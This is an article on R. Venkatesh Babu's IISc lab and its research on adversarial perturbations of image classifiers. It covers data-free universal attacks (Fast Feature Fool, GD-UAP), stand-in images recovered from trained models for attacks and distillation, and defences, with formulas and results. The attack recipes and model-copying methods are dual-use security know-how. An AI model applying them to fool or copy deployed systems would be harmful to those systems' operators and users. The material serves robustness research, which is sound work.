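# R. Venkatesh Babu's research on adversarial robustness and data-free attacks on neural networks

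## Babu's laboratory and the problem of adversarial images

R. Venkatesh Babu is a computer vision researcher and professor at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore, where he chairs the Department of Computational and Data Sciences and leads the Vision and AI Lab, formerly the Video Analytics Lab. Since 2017, part of his group has worked on a weakness of image classifiers, the neural networks that sort photographs into fixed classes such as "hummingbird" or "gibbon". These networks can pick the wrong class when a photograph contains an adversarial perturbation, a deliberately computed change that a person would hardly notice. The group has computed perturbations without using a network's training images, trained networks to resist perturbations, and devised harder tests of that resistance.

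Babu took his doctorate in electrical engineering at IISc, held research posts in Norway, France and Singapore, and spent a couple of years in industry before returning to IISc in August 2010, according to the Vision and AI Lab. His early papers deal mostly with tracking objects and analysing compressed video. Students are the first authors of most of the robustness papers. Konda Reddy Mopuri, who finished his doctorate in 2018 and now teaches at IIT Hyderabad, led the early attacks. Sravanti Addepalli, who finished in 2024 and went to Google DeepMind, led much of the later work. Vivek B.S. and Gaurang Sriramanan also worked on several of the papers, mostly those on defences.

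### The robustness papers in order

The work began with universal perturbations, single patterns that change a network's prediction on most of the images they are added to. In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017) made one without training images. In 2018, Mopuri, Aditya Ganeshan and Babu extended the idea to other vision tasks with a method called GD-UAP. NAG, another 2018 project, trained a generator to produce many universal perturbations for the same network. In *Research related to the Robustness aspect of DNNs*, Mopuri calls NAG the first attempt to capture the whole distribution of these perturbations.

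From 2018 to 2022 the group also extracted substitute training images from trained models and, by 2022, a working copy of a model that returns only its chosen label. The group's work on adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images, also began in 2018, with a paper by Vivek, Mopuri and Babu. Most of its papers on the subject had appeared by 2022, though the Vision and AI Lab lists one more from October 2024. In 2023 Soumalya Nandi, Addepalli, Harsh Rangwani and Babu presented a workshop paper on certified robustness. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a set limit changes the answer on a given image, though in some methods the proof holds only with high probability. This is a stronger guarantee than surviving the particular attacks used in a test.

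Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu noticed that existing attacks changed the label but left much of the network's internal description of the image usable, so a program that wrote captions from that description could still work. Their 2019 Feature Disruptive Attack damages the description itself. According to IISc's *FDA*, the attack disrupts captioning and style transfer without using any information about those tasks.

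The lab now publishes more on generating images than on attacking classifiers, and some of this work is about bias. Rishubh Parihar and colleagues, whose method appears in IISc's *Balancing Act*, correct a generator that favours one demographic group when it generates faces. They make the correction during generation because nobody can remove every bias from the training data. In a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Abhipsa Basu, Aviral Gupta, Abhijnya Bhat and Babu use generators to reduce bias in classifiers. According to IISc's *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, corrections made during training work less well the more imbalanced the data are, so the four researchers produce synthetic training images balanced across groups. Babu also co-authored a 2025 workshop paper, led by Shashank Agnihotri, on how well safety training in language models survives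 tampering.

### What Babu has said in public

Babu's public remarks about reliability are few and practical. In February 2020, he spoke to the Deccan Herald for its article *City scientists develop method to protect image recognition systems*, giving the example of a network that mistakes a hummingbird for a gibbon after someone adds the right noise to the image. He said this may look like a prank, but a military model could misread a satellite picture of an enemy airfield in the same way. He compared his group's attacks to writing computer viruses to test anti-virus software, and said that India lagged behind other countries in the field. The newspaper reported that fewer than 20 of about 1,000 papers worldwide came from India. The airfield example was hypothetical, and the systems his team had beaten by then were in-house.

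In the abstract of his talk *Vulnerability of Deep Networks*, Babu wrote that deep models reach human level on many tasks, yet small, structured noise can change their predictions drastically. In *From Expert to Amateur*, a September 2018 IISc note on GD-UAP, his group urges a better understanding of neural networks before anyone relies on them for critical decisions such as autonomous driving. None of these statements addresses AI governance or existential risk, and the technical papers give no basis for inferring his opinions on either.

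### How a small change does its damage

A computer stores a colour photograph as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. A classifier passes these numbers through layers of arithmetic, using weights learned in training, and returns a score for each class. During training, the loss measures how far the scores are from the right answer, and its gradient shows which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and use the gradient to adjust the pixels so that the loss increases.

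The perturbation bound limits how much an attacker may change each value in an image, though every value may change at once. If a pixel's red value is 120, a bound of 8/255 allows the attacker to set it anywhere from 112 to 128, and a bound of 10/255 anywhere from 110 to 130. Mathematicians call this an $\ell_\infty$ bound because it limits the largest single change rather than the total, and they usually write its size as $\varepsilon$.

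*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known explanation of why changing each value by eight levels out of 255 can be enough to fool a classifier. Suppose the classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the sum, the sum rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. This rise can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is kept small, because an image has so many inputs. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with weights of size 0.01, changing each value by one level shifts the sum by about 1,500. Random changes of one level would typically shift it by about 4, because they mostly cancel out.

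Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for adversarial images to fool them, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. The attack that follows from this argument takes little computation and fools many kinds of network. That is decent evidence for the argument, though it does not rule out other causes.

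### One gradient step or many

That attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss. The function sgn keeps only the sign of the gradient at each value. With a bound of 8/255, the red value of 120 becomes 128 or 112, or stays at 120 in the rare case that its gradient is zero. The attack requires only one gradient computation.

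A gradient is only accurate close to the point where it was computed, though, and one jump of full size may land somewhere less damaging than the calculation promised. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes shorter steps and looks again after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, the set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the permitted perturbations, and $\Pi$ returns any value outside the bound to the bound. With steps of 2, the red value might go from 120 to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, and $\Pi$ would return it to 128. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the value reverses direction, which can't happen in FGSM's single step.

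In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Under attacks with a bound of 8/255, it classified 56.1% correctly against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% against PGD with twenty. These last three figures are robust accuracies, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and bound. Reports of robust accuracy need to name the attack, because the same network scored about ten points higher against FGSM than against twenty-step PGD.

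Both formulas need the gradient, so the attacker must know the network's architecture and weights, which makes this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge but can compute the perturbation on another available model, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the target. It often does, since differently built networks tend to make mistakes on the same perturbed images, though a transferred attack is usually weaker. When Mądry and colleagues took their seven-step PGD images from a separately trained copy of the network, robust accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 50.0% in the white-box case. Images computed on a copy with ordinary training had almost no effect, and accuracy stayed at 86.0%.

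### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For one image $x$ with label $y$, the maximum is the loss under the permitted perturbation $\delta$ that increases it most. Finding that perturbation is the attacker's problem. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over images drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The minimum means that training looks for weights that make the average as small as possible. In practice, the program runs PGD on each image in a batch, updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels, and moves on to the next batch.

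If the inner loss were small for every permitted $\delta$, no perturbation within the bound could fool the network. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. PGD finds a high point of the loss, which may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient-following attacks would not do much better. They acknowledged that isolated higher points might still exist. Robust accuracy measured with any particular attack is therefore an upper limit on the true figure.

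Training with seven-step PGD also requires seven extra gradient computations before every weight update, whereas FGSM requires one. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM training to cut a network's error rate on perturbed handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but those digits were also perturbed with FGSM. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at larger perturbation bounds, the networks overfitted to its narrow range of images and showed no resistance to PGD. Much of the later defence work in Babu's group aims to provide the protection of multi-step training with nearly as little computation as single-step training.

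### One perturbation for every image

FGSM and PGD start afresh with each photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one fixed pattern could serve for nearly all of them. Writing $\hat{k}(x)$ for the label that the network gives to image $x$, they looked for a perturbation $v$ such that

$$\|v\|_\infty \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}_{x}\big(\hat{k}(x+v)\neq\hat{k}(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

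The first condition bounds the perturbation, here by $\xi = 10$ on the 0 to 255 scale. The second requires the label to change on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of natural images, where $\delta$ is now a small tolerance rather than a perturbation.

Their algorithm starts with $v$ at zero and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current $v$ already changes an image's label, the algorithm skips that image. If not, it computes the smallest further change that would move the perturbed image across the nearest class boundary, adds that change to $v$ and trims the result back to the bound. It makes several passes through the set, until $v$ changes the labels of enough images.

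Using 10,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method produced patterns that changed the label on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 unseen images, depending on which of six networks was the target. The patterns also transferred between networks, and one computed on VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to protect the most vulnerable network by training it further on perturbed images, but a newly computed pattern still fooled it on 76.2% of images.

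These percentages are fooling rates, which are easy to confuse with robust accuracy. The fooling rate is the share of test images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added, whether or not the original label was right. A useless network that gives every image the same label therefore has a fooling rate of zero. Suppose a network labels 70 of 100 photographs correctly, and a perturbation changes the labels of 60, of which 50 had been right and 10 wrong. If 4 of those 10 wrong labels become correct, the fooling rate is 60% and the network now labels 24 photographs correctly, 20 from before and 4 new ones. Its robust accuracy under this perturbation is 24%, not the 40% obtained by subtracting the fooling rate from 100%.

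The algorithm needs images. For the network GoogLeNet, it achieved a fooling rate of 78.9% with 10,000 images and still exceeded 30% with 500, fewer than one per class. Without any images, it has nothing to push across a boundary, so $v$ stays at zero.

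## Universal perturbations made without training images

Fast Feature Fool, which Mopuri and colleagues presented at the British Machine Vision Conference in September 2017, searches for a faint pattern that produces the largest possible activity inside the network, without using class boundaries. Adding the pattern to a photograph is meant to drown out the useful signals with this meaningless activity.

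### From random noise to a perturbation

The target networks are convolutional. Each convolution layer slides small filters across its input and outputs a grid of numbers, called activations, which are large where the input matches a filter. A function called a ReLU then replaces every negative activation with zero. Early filters match edges and patches of colour, and later ones match textures and parts of objects.

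The attacker starts by drawing a random number between −10 and +10 for each colour value of each pixel. This noise, $\delta$, goes into the trained network by itself, with no photograph underneath, and the weights stay frozen. The attacker averages the activations in each convolution layer and computes

$$\text{Loss}(\delta) = -\log\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{K}\bar{l}_i(\delta)\Big)\quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty<\xi$$

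Here $\bar{l}_i(\delta)$ is the mean activation at layer $i$, $K$ is the number of layers, and $\xi$ is the perturbation bound, again 10. An optimiser uses the gradient of this loss to change the noise so that the loss falls and the product of the activations rises. The formula contains no labels or classes.

Mopuri and colleagues multiplied the layer averages because products gave stronger perturbations than sums. Suppose one version of the noise produces mean activations of 10 and 1 in two layers, and another produces 5 and 5. The first has the larger sum (11 against 10), but the second has the larger product (25 against 10). Maximising the product therefore favours the version that disturbs both layers. Taking the logarithm of the product doesn't change which version scores higher, but it avoids extremely small numbers. It also makes it easy to see how much each layer counts. The slope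 of $\log l$ is $1/l$, so a small increase in the layer at 1 counts ten times as much as the same increase in the layer at 10.

After every update, the attacker clips the noise to the bound. The loss has no minimum, so the optimiser keeps making the noise larger, and more and more values reach the bound, where further updates in the same direction have no effect. The attacker therefore scales the noise down to the range from −5 to +5 every 300 updates, which preserves its pattern and gives it room to change. The attacker stops when the loss levels off, and uses 1,000 held-out images to choose which version of the noise to save.

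### Comparison with the data-driven method

On 50,000 ImageNet images, the finished patterns had fooling rates of 81.59% on VGG-F and 80.92% on CaffeNet, both fairly shallow networks. The rates were lower on the deeper networks, at 56.44% on GoogLeNet, 47.10% on VGG-16 and 43.62% on VGG-19. When Mopuri and colleagues tried each pattern on the four networks it was not made for, the fooling rate averaged 41.31%.

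They then gave the data-driven algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues different numbers of ImageNet training images. On GoogLeNet, the algorithm reached 49% with 2,000 images and 69% with 4,000, overtaking Fast Feature Fool somewhere between the two. On VGG-F, it was still behind with 4,000 images, at 64.14%, but ahead with 10,000, at 93.7%.

Fast Feature Fool is also much faster, taking 128 seconds on GoogLeNet, while the data-driven algorithm took 13,781 seconds (nearly four hours) with 10,000 images. The attacker has to do the computation only once, though, so the difference in speed matters less than it seems to.

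A more telling comparison gives the data-driven algorithm images from the wrong dataset. Mopuri and colleagues ran it on Places-205, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and beaches, to attack a GoogLeNet trained to recognize objects in ImageNet. The fooling rate was 28.17%, about half of Fast Feature Fool's 56.44% and lower than the 31% the algorithm had reached with 500 ImageNet images. In the reverse test, which used ImageNet images to attack a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, the data-driven algorithm reached 52.53% and Fast Feature Fool 78.08%. The gaps were smaller on CaffeNet, at 8 to 10 percentage points.

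### What GD-UAP changed

Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, revised the attack and named it GD-UAP. In its strongest version without images, the loss is

$$\text{Loss}(\delta) = -\sum_{d\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma)}\log\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{K}\|l_i(d+\delta)\|_2\Big)\quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty<\xi$$

The $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared activations, replaces the mean. Squaring gives more weight to strong activations. For example, a layer with activations 4, 0, 0 and 0 has the same mean as a layer with four 1s, but twice the norm. In a comparison on three networks using real training images, the norm raised the fooling rate by about 3 points on average.

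The symbol $d$ stands for Gaussian noise that takes the place of a photograph. The perturbation's values never exceed 10, while a photograph's go up to 255, so a pattern that strongly activates the network by itself may have little effect when added to a real image. The attacker therefore adds the perturbation to noise with the same mean as the training images and a spread chosen so that 99.9% of its values lie between 0 and 255. A simpler version leaves out $d$ and feeds in the perturbation alone, as before.

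Mopuri and colleagues also replaced the fixed schedule for rescaling the perturbation. Late in a run, 300 updates may be too few for its values to reach the bound again, and shrinking it before they do wastes effort. GD-UAP tracks the share of values at the bound and halves the perturbation only when that share has almost stopped growing.

The table gives white-box fooling rates in per cent, all with a bound of 10/255.

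| Network | Random noise | Fast Feature Fool | GD-UAP, perturbation alone | GD-UAP with Gaussian noise | Data-driven method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9 | 80.92 | 84.88 | 87.02 | 93.1 |
| VGG-F | 12.62 | 81.59 | 85.96 | 91.81 | 93.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 10.29 | 56.44 | 58.62 | 71.44 | 78.5 |
| VGG-16 | 8.62 | 47.10 | 45.47 | 63.08 | 77.8 |
| VGG-19 | 8.40 | 43.62 | 40.68 | 64.67 | 80.8 |
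| ResNet-152 | 8.99 | – | 29.78 | 37.3 | 84.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the Gaussian noise. Without it, GD-UAP did slightly worse than Fast Feature Fool on VGG-16 and VGG-19, despite the new norm and the better rescaling. Adding the noise raised the fooling rate by about 12 points on average and by 24 on VGG-19. But noise alone is not enough, because when Mopuri and colleagues gave the same kind of noise to the data-driven algorithm, its fooling rate on GoogLeNet was 10.56%, about the same as a random pattern's.

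With the noise, GD-UAP changed an average of 69.24% of labels in white-box attacks and 45.13% in black-box attacks, where a perturbation computed on one network was applied to another. Even the black-box average is several times the 8 to 13% changed by the table's random patterns of the same size.

ResNet-152 is the exception, at 37.3%. Perturbations computed on CaffeNet and VGG-F did slightly better against it, at 38.57% and 40.72%, without using its weights. When a white-box attack does worse than a black-box one, the cause is probably a weak attack rather than a robust network. The data-driven method's 84.0% supports this explanation, as does the 66.68% that GD-UAP reached when Mopuri and colleagues replaced the noise with real training images.

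Other groups have since confirmed that the attack works, though their figures differ. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) compares a newer attack with GD-UAP, which it lists at 90.01% on VGG-16 and 45.87% on GoogLeNet. The 2018 figures were 63.08% and 71.44%. Different copies of the trained networks or different settings might explain the gaps.

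Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested both of the group's attacks on a ResNet-50 that classified 76.1% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. Fast Feature Fool reduced accuracy to 42.49%, and GD-UAP without noise reduced it to 36.01%. The GD-UAP variant matched to the data's mean and spread reduced it only to 59.6%, although this kind of information had helped most in 2018. Its benefit seems to depend on the network or the implementation. The data-driven attack reduced accuracy to 13.67%.

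### Why a pattern computed alone disturbs real images

The simpler loss doesn't guarantee that a perturbation that strongly activates a network without an image will also do harm when added to a photograph. It would if the network were linear, because the response to the two together would be the sum of the responses to each. Mopuri and colleagues found that this doesn't hold for VGG-16, where the change that the perturbation caused in an image's final convolutional features differed in size from the features it produced alone. But the two sizes were strongly correlated, so raising one tends to raise the other, which is enough for the attack to work.

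They also found that the disturbance grew from layer to layer, relative to the original activations. At the input to the last layer, which assigns the classes, the shift was 0.87 times the size of the original signal for the perturbation computed alone, 1.14 times for the one computed with Gaussian noise and 3.17 times for the one computed with training images. The fooling rates rose in the same order, from 45.47% to 63.08% to 77.77%. This is good evidence that the perturbations work through over-activation, though it comes from a single, fairly old network.

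### Segmentation and depth

Since the loss mentions no classes, an attacker can use it unchanged on networks that do other jobs. Measuring success is harder, because a network that outputs a map has no single label to flip. Mopuri and colleagues defined a generalised fooling rate:

$$\text{GFR}(M) = \frac{R - M(\hat{y}_\delta, \hat{y})}{R}$$

$M$ is any performance score that runs from 0 to $R$. It normally compares a model's output with the ground truth, but here it compares the output on the perturbed image, $\hat{y}_\delta$, with the output on the clean image, $\hat{y}$. If the perturbation doesn't change the output, $M$ equals $R$ and the rate is zero. For a classifier, if $M$ is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same, the formula gives the ordinary fooling rate.

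In semantic segmentation, a network assigns every pixel to a category such as "person" or "background". The usual score, mean intersection over union, compares two maps of these assignments. For each category, the number of pixels that both maps assign to it is divided by the number that at least one map does, and the results are averaged over the categories. On FCN-8s-VGG, a segmentation network built from VGG-16, GD-UAP with Gaussian noise had a generalised fooling rate of 55.04%, compared with 9.24% for a random pattern. The network's score against the true maps fell from 65.49 to 39.08.

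The group also attacked Monodepth, which estimates distances from a single photograph of a street. Without the attack, one version estimated the depth of 82.9% of pixels to within a factor of 1.25. The perturbation made with Gaussian noise cut this to 46.0%, a generalised fooling rate of 47.6%. This was lower than the 63.8% that would have come from predicting the average depth of the training set for every pixel.

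A perturbation computed on real street images had a lower rate on this measure, 24.3%, but caused about three times the squared relative error of the noise-based one. It changed the estimated depth of fewer pixels, but by much more, and nearby objects often vanished from the depth map, which is probably the worse failure for a car.

### Filtering the perturbation out

A perturbation this faint might not survive ordinary image processing. Mopuri and colleagues tested this by applying several filters to images before passing them to GoogLeNet. They got these results for GD-UAP with Gaussian noise.

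| Filter | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.74 | 71.44 |
| JPEG compression, 75% quality | 67.50 | 51.22 |
| JPEG compression, 50% quality | 64.16 | 41.84 |
| Bilateral smoothing | 60.28 | 21.50 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 58.12 | 35.62 |
| Median smoothing | 51.78 | 46.98 |

The most effective filter was bilateral smoothing, which averages neighbouring pixels only when their colours are similar and so preserves edges. It cut the fooling rate by 50 percentage points but also reduced accuracy on clean images by nine. Mopuri and colleagues considered that loss of accuracy unacceptable and called filters a poor defence.

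That seems too strong as a general conclusion. A service under constant attack would benefit greatly from bilateral smoothing, but one that is rarely attacked would lose nine points of accuracy for very little benefit. Light JPEG compression lowers accuracy by only about two points and still prevents some of the damage. However, the test favoured the filters, because nobody recomputed the perturbation with the filter in place. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could include it in the optimisation and would probably do better.

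The group also tested a perturbation rectifying network, which cleans images before they reach the classifier. It cut the fooling rate of the data-driven method from 78.5% to 21.35% with almost no loss of accuracy, but the rate for GD-UAP was still 46.60%. The network's designers had trained it only on perturbations from the data-driven method.

### How far "data-free" goes

Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey*, call an attack data-independent if it uses no images from the target's training distribution. The term doesn't cover access to the model, and both attacks need a complete model, including its weights, because they send gradients back through every layer. If the target's weights are secret, both depend on a surrogate model.

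In the tests of transfer between architectures, the surrogate and the target had both been trained on ImageNet, so the attack still relied on a network trained on the target's data, even if the attacker never used that data. In 2017, Mopuri and colleagues took perturbations made for ImageNet-trained networks and tested them on the same architectures trained on scenes. The fooling rate changed by 6.10 points on GoogLeNet and 3.96 on VGG-16, compared with 24.50 and 18.89 for the data-driven method. That is encouraging for an attacker, but the architectures matched and both datasets contain everyday colour photographs, so the test doesn't establish whether a perturbation would carry over to a network trained on, say, X-rays.

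Both attacks still use some images. Fast Feature Fool uses 1,000 held-out images to help decide which version of the perturbation to keep, but Mopuri and colleagues didn't specify where they came from. If they came from ImageNet, the attack falls just outside the survey's definition. GD-UAP avoids this uncertainty when attacking ImageNet classifiers by using 1,000 images from Pascal VOC, a different collection. Both attacks use the images only to choose among finished perturbations, never to compute gradients, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the images show.

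The GD-UAP results with Gaussian noise, including the 69.24% average, also depend on the mean of the training images. This is a minor dependence, since people who publish a trained network often include the mean so that users can prepare their images correctly. GD-UAP can fairly be described as working without training images, but it still uses information about the target.

### What the fooling rate hides

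A fooling rate counts a switch from one breed of terrier to another the same as a switch from a stop sign to a bird. The difference matters in practice because about 12% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dogs. In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) proposed finer measures and tested them on 10,000 images that the networks had classified correctly.

One measure of an attack is how far the original label falls in the network's ranking of classes. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, nearly always just swapped the first and second labels, and never pushed the original below third place. GD-UAP pushed it much further down. On a scale where DeepFool scored 0.02, GD-UAP scored 0.58 on CaffeNet and 0.50 on GoogLeNet, while the data-driven universal perturbation scored 0.33 and 0.28. By this measure, GD-UAP does more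 damage than the data-driven perturbation, despite its lower fooling rate on both networks. The image-by-image PGD attack scored higher still, at 0.79 and 0.83.

Two further measures count a changed label only if the old and new classes differ enough, either in meaning, according to a dictionary-like hierarchy of words, or in appearance. Universal perturbations did consistently well on both. They tend to push images into a few "sink" classes regardless of what the images show. After the data-driven attack on GoogLeNet, the predicted labels for 50,000 images covered only 17% of the available classes. DeepFool, by contrast, changed a label from mixing bowl to eggnog, a related class because eggnog usually comes in a bowl.

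These measures also have weaknesses. Mopuri and colleagues had to choose the thresholds for "different enough", and they took visual similarity from the weights of the network under attack. Classes that are far apart in the hierarchy can also look alike, as brain coral and jackfruit do. For some uses, any change of label is serious, and the plain fooling rate is then the right measure.

The same concern motivated the group's Feature Disruptive Attack, which weakens the activations that support the current prediction and strengthens the rest. IISc's *FDA* reports that the attack cut a captioning program's score for agreement with human captions from 103.21 to 4.90, while PGD cut it to about 48.

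## Stand-in training images recovered from the model

Over-activation attacks try to cause a wrong label indirectly, by disturbing the network. Attacks that target the label directly tend to fool the network on more images, but they need images to work on. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (Mopuri, Uppala and Babu, 2018) makes stand-in images from the trained network, whose weights were learned from its training images and should still hold some information about them. The attacker first uses the weights to make the stand-ins, called class impressions, and then trains a second network to produce perturbations that fool the first one on these images.

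### From noise to a class impression

The attacker picks a class, such as squirrel monkey, and starts with an image of random values between 0 and 255. The weights stay fixed while an optimiser changes the pixels to find

$$CI_c = \arg\max_x\; f_c^{\text{pre}}(x)$$

Here $f_c^{\text{pre}}(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ before softmax, the final step, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Maximising the score avoids a problem with maximising the probability, which an optimiser can raise just by lowering the scores of other classes. Suppose only two classes matter, with scores of 5 for squirrel monkey and 3 for its rival. The probability of squirrel monkey is then 88%. Lowering the rival's score to 0 raises it to 99%, even though the image looks no more like a monkey.

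A good stand-in image should still represent its class after a slight tilt or crop, just as a photograph of a monkey still shows a monkey. During the optimisation, the attacker therefore rotates the image by up to 5 degrees, rescales it by a few per cent, crops it, shifts its colours and adds noise of up to 10 levels.

Photographs also vary in how easy they are to classify. To imitate this, the attacker draws a random confidence between 0.55 and 0.99 before each run, and stops when the network reaches it. Ten runs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes produce 10,000 class impressions. They clearly aren't photographs, but they contain natural-looking patterns that recur in different places and orientations. The attack only requires that the network confidently assign them to the right classes.

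### Training a generator on the stand-ins

In the second stage, the attacker trains a generator, a network that turns ten random numbers into a perturbation with a bound of 10/255. Its first objective is the fooling loss:

$$L_f = -\log\big(1 - f_c(x+v)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a class impression, $v$ is the perturbation, $c$ is the label the target network gives to $x$ alone, and $f_c$ is the softmax probability of that label. The loss is 2.30 if the network still gives the original label a probability of 0.9, and falls to 0.11 if that probability drops to 0.1. Training therefore favours perturbations that lower the original label's probability until another label overtakes it.

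With this loss alone, the generator might learn one strong perturbation and produce it for any random numbers. A diversity loss discourages this:

$$L_d = -\sum_{i\neq j} d\big(f(x+v_i),\, f(x+v_j)\big)$$

One of the two equally weighted losses compares the target's outputs for the same class impression under two different perturbations, $v_i$ and $v_j$, and falls as the distance $d$ between those outputs grows. On VGG-F, 95% of the labels predicted after the attack covered 212 classes, compared with 173 for the data-driven algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

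In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) trained the same kind of generator with the same fooling loss and a very similar diversity loss, but on 10,000 real ImageNet photographs. Comparing the two generators shows fairly cleanly how much an attacker loses by using stand-ins. The table lists their white-box fooling rates in per cent.

| Network | Class impressions | NAG, with real photographs |
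|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 92.37 | 94.10 |
| CaffeNet | 89.04 | 96.44 |
| GoogLeNet | 75.28 | 90.37 |
| VGG-16 | 71.59 | 77.57 |
| VGG-19 | 72.84 or 69.45 | 83.78 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.72 | 87.24 |

The loss is small on VGG-F but exceeds 26 points on ResNet-152, the deepest of the six. Mopuri and colleagues report a mean of 76.41% for class impressions, compared with 56.58% for Fast Feature Fool and 84.67% for the data-driven algorithm. Their tables list two different figures for VGG-19, 69.45% and 72.84%. The first is probably a copying error, because it is also the rate at which VGG-19's perturbations fooled VGG-16. Using 72.84% would raise the mean to 76.97%.

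In black-box attacks, perturbations trained on class impressions changed 56.1% of labels on average over all pairs of different networks, compared with 52.3% for the older data-driven algorithm, which had real images. NAG, which also used real images, averaged 62.6% on the same pairs, so the advantage of class impressions over the older algorithm probably comes from the way the perturbations are trained rather than from the stand-in images.

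Mopuri and colleagues also tried to defend a network by retraining it on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images. After two passes through the data, the existing generator's fooling rate dropped from 75.28% to 62.51%. When they retrained the generator against the updated network, the rate rose to 68.72%. Further rounds didn't make the network much more robust. They didn't name the network, though 75.28% matches their result for GoogLeNet. Two passes is short for adversarial training, so the test is better evidence about quick repairs than about adversarial training in general.

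### Using stand-ins to copy a network

Stand-in images are also useful for knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Companies use distillation to fit models onto phones, but may not be allowed to keep or share the original training data. An attacker can also use the student as a surrogate for the teacher.

Class impressions are poor teaching material because the optimiser pushes each one towards a single class. A student also learns from the smaller probabilities, such as a photograph of a cat that the teacher considers slightly dog-like. Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks*, therefore chose a whole set of target probabilities for each stand-in. They estimated how similar two classes look to the teacher from the weights $w_i$ and $w_j$ that produce their scores in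 the last layer:

$$C(i,j) = \frac{w_i^{\top} w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

The similarity between two classes is the cosine of the angle between their sets of weights, so it is close to 1 if they point in nearly the same direction. After rescaling, the similarities set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of numbers that add up to 1. A typical draw for "cat" might give most of the probability to cat and some to dog, but little to aeroplane. An optimiser then changes a noisy image until the teacher's output matches the draw.

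On CIFAR-10, a student trained on 40,000 of these images classified 69.56% of real test photographs correctly, while one distilled with the 50,000 original images reached 80.08%. On handwritten digits, the corresponding figures were 98.77% and 99.25%.

*DeGAN* (Addepalli, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) uses proxy images, meaning any available photographs that are not the training data. A generator makes images, a discriminator learns to tell them from the proxies, and the trained classifier, with its weights frozen, assigns them to classes. The generator learns to make images that resemble the proxies and that the classifier labels confidently, with each batch spread about evenly across the classes. With proxy photographs from 90 classes that did not overlap with CIFAR-10's ten, the CIFAR-10 student reached 80.55%, compared with 74.58% when the proxies were used directly and 81.78% with the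 real training images.

The student's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of proxy images. It fell to 59.53% with proxies showing only backgrounds such as roads and clouds, and to 55.05% with pictures of house numbers. Both are worse than the 69.56% that Nayak and colleagues got from a nearly identical teacher without any images, so an attacker with badly matched photographs may do better not to use them.

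Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues later used the 2019 stand-ins for attacks as well, in *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021), which Babu did not co-author. They called the stand-ins data impressions and used them to train a perturbation generator with the losses from 2018. For an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, the fooling rate was 94.23% with data impressions and 90.18% with class impressions. The advantage was about 5 points on two sets of small greyscale images. All three datasets have only ten classes, so these results don't establish that the improvement would hold on ImageNet.

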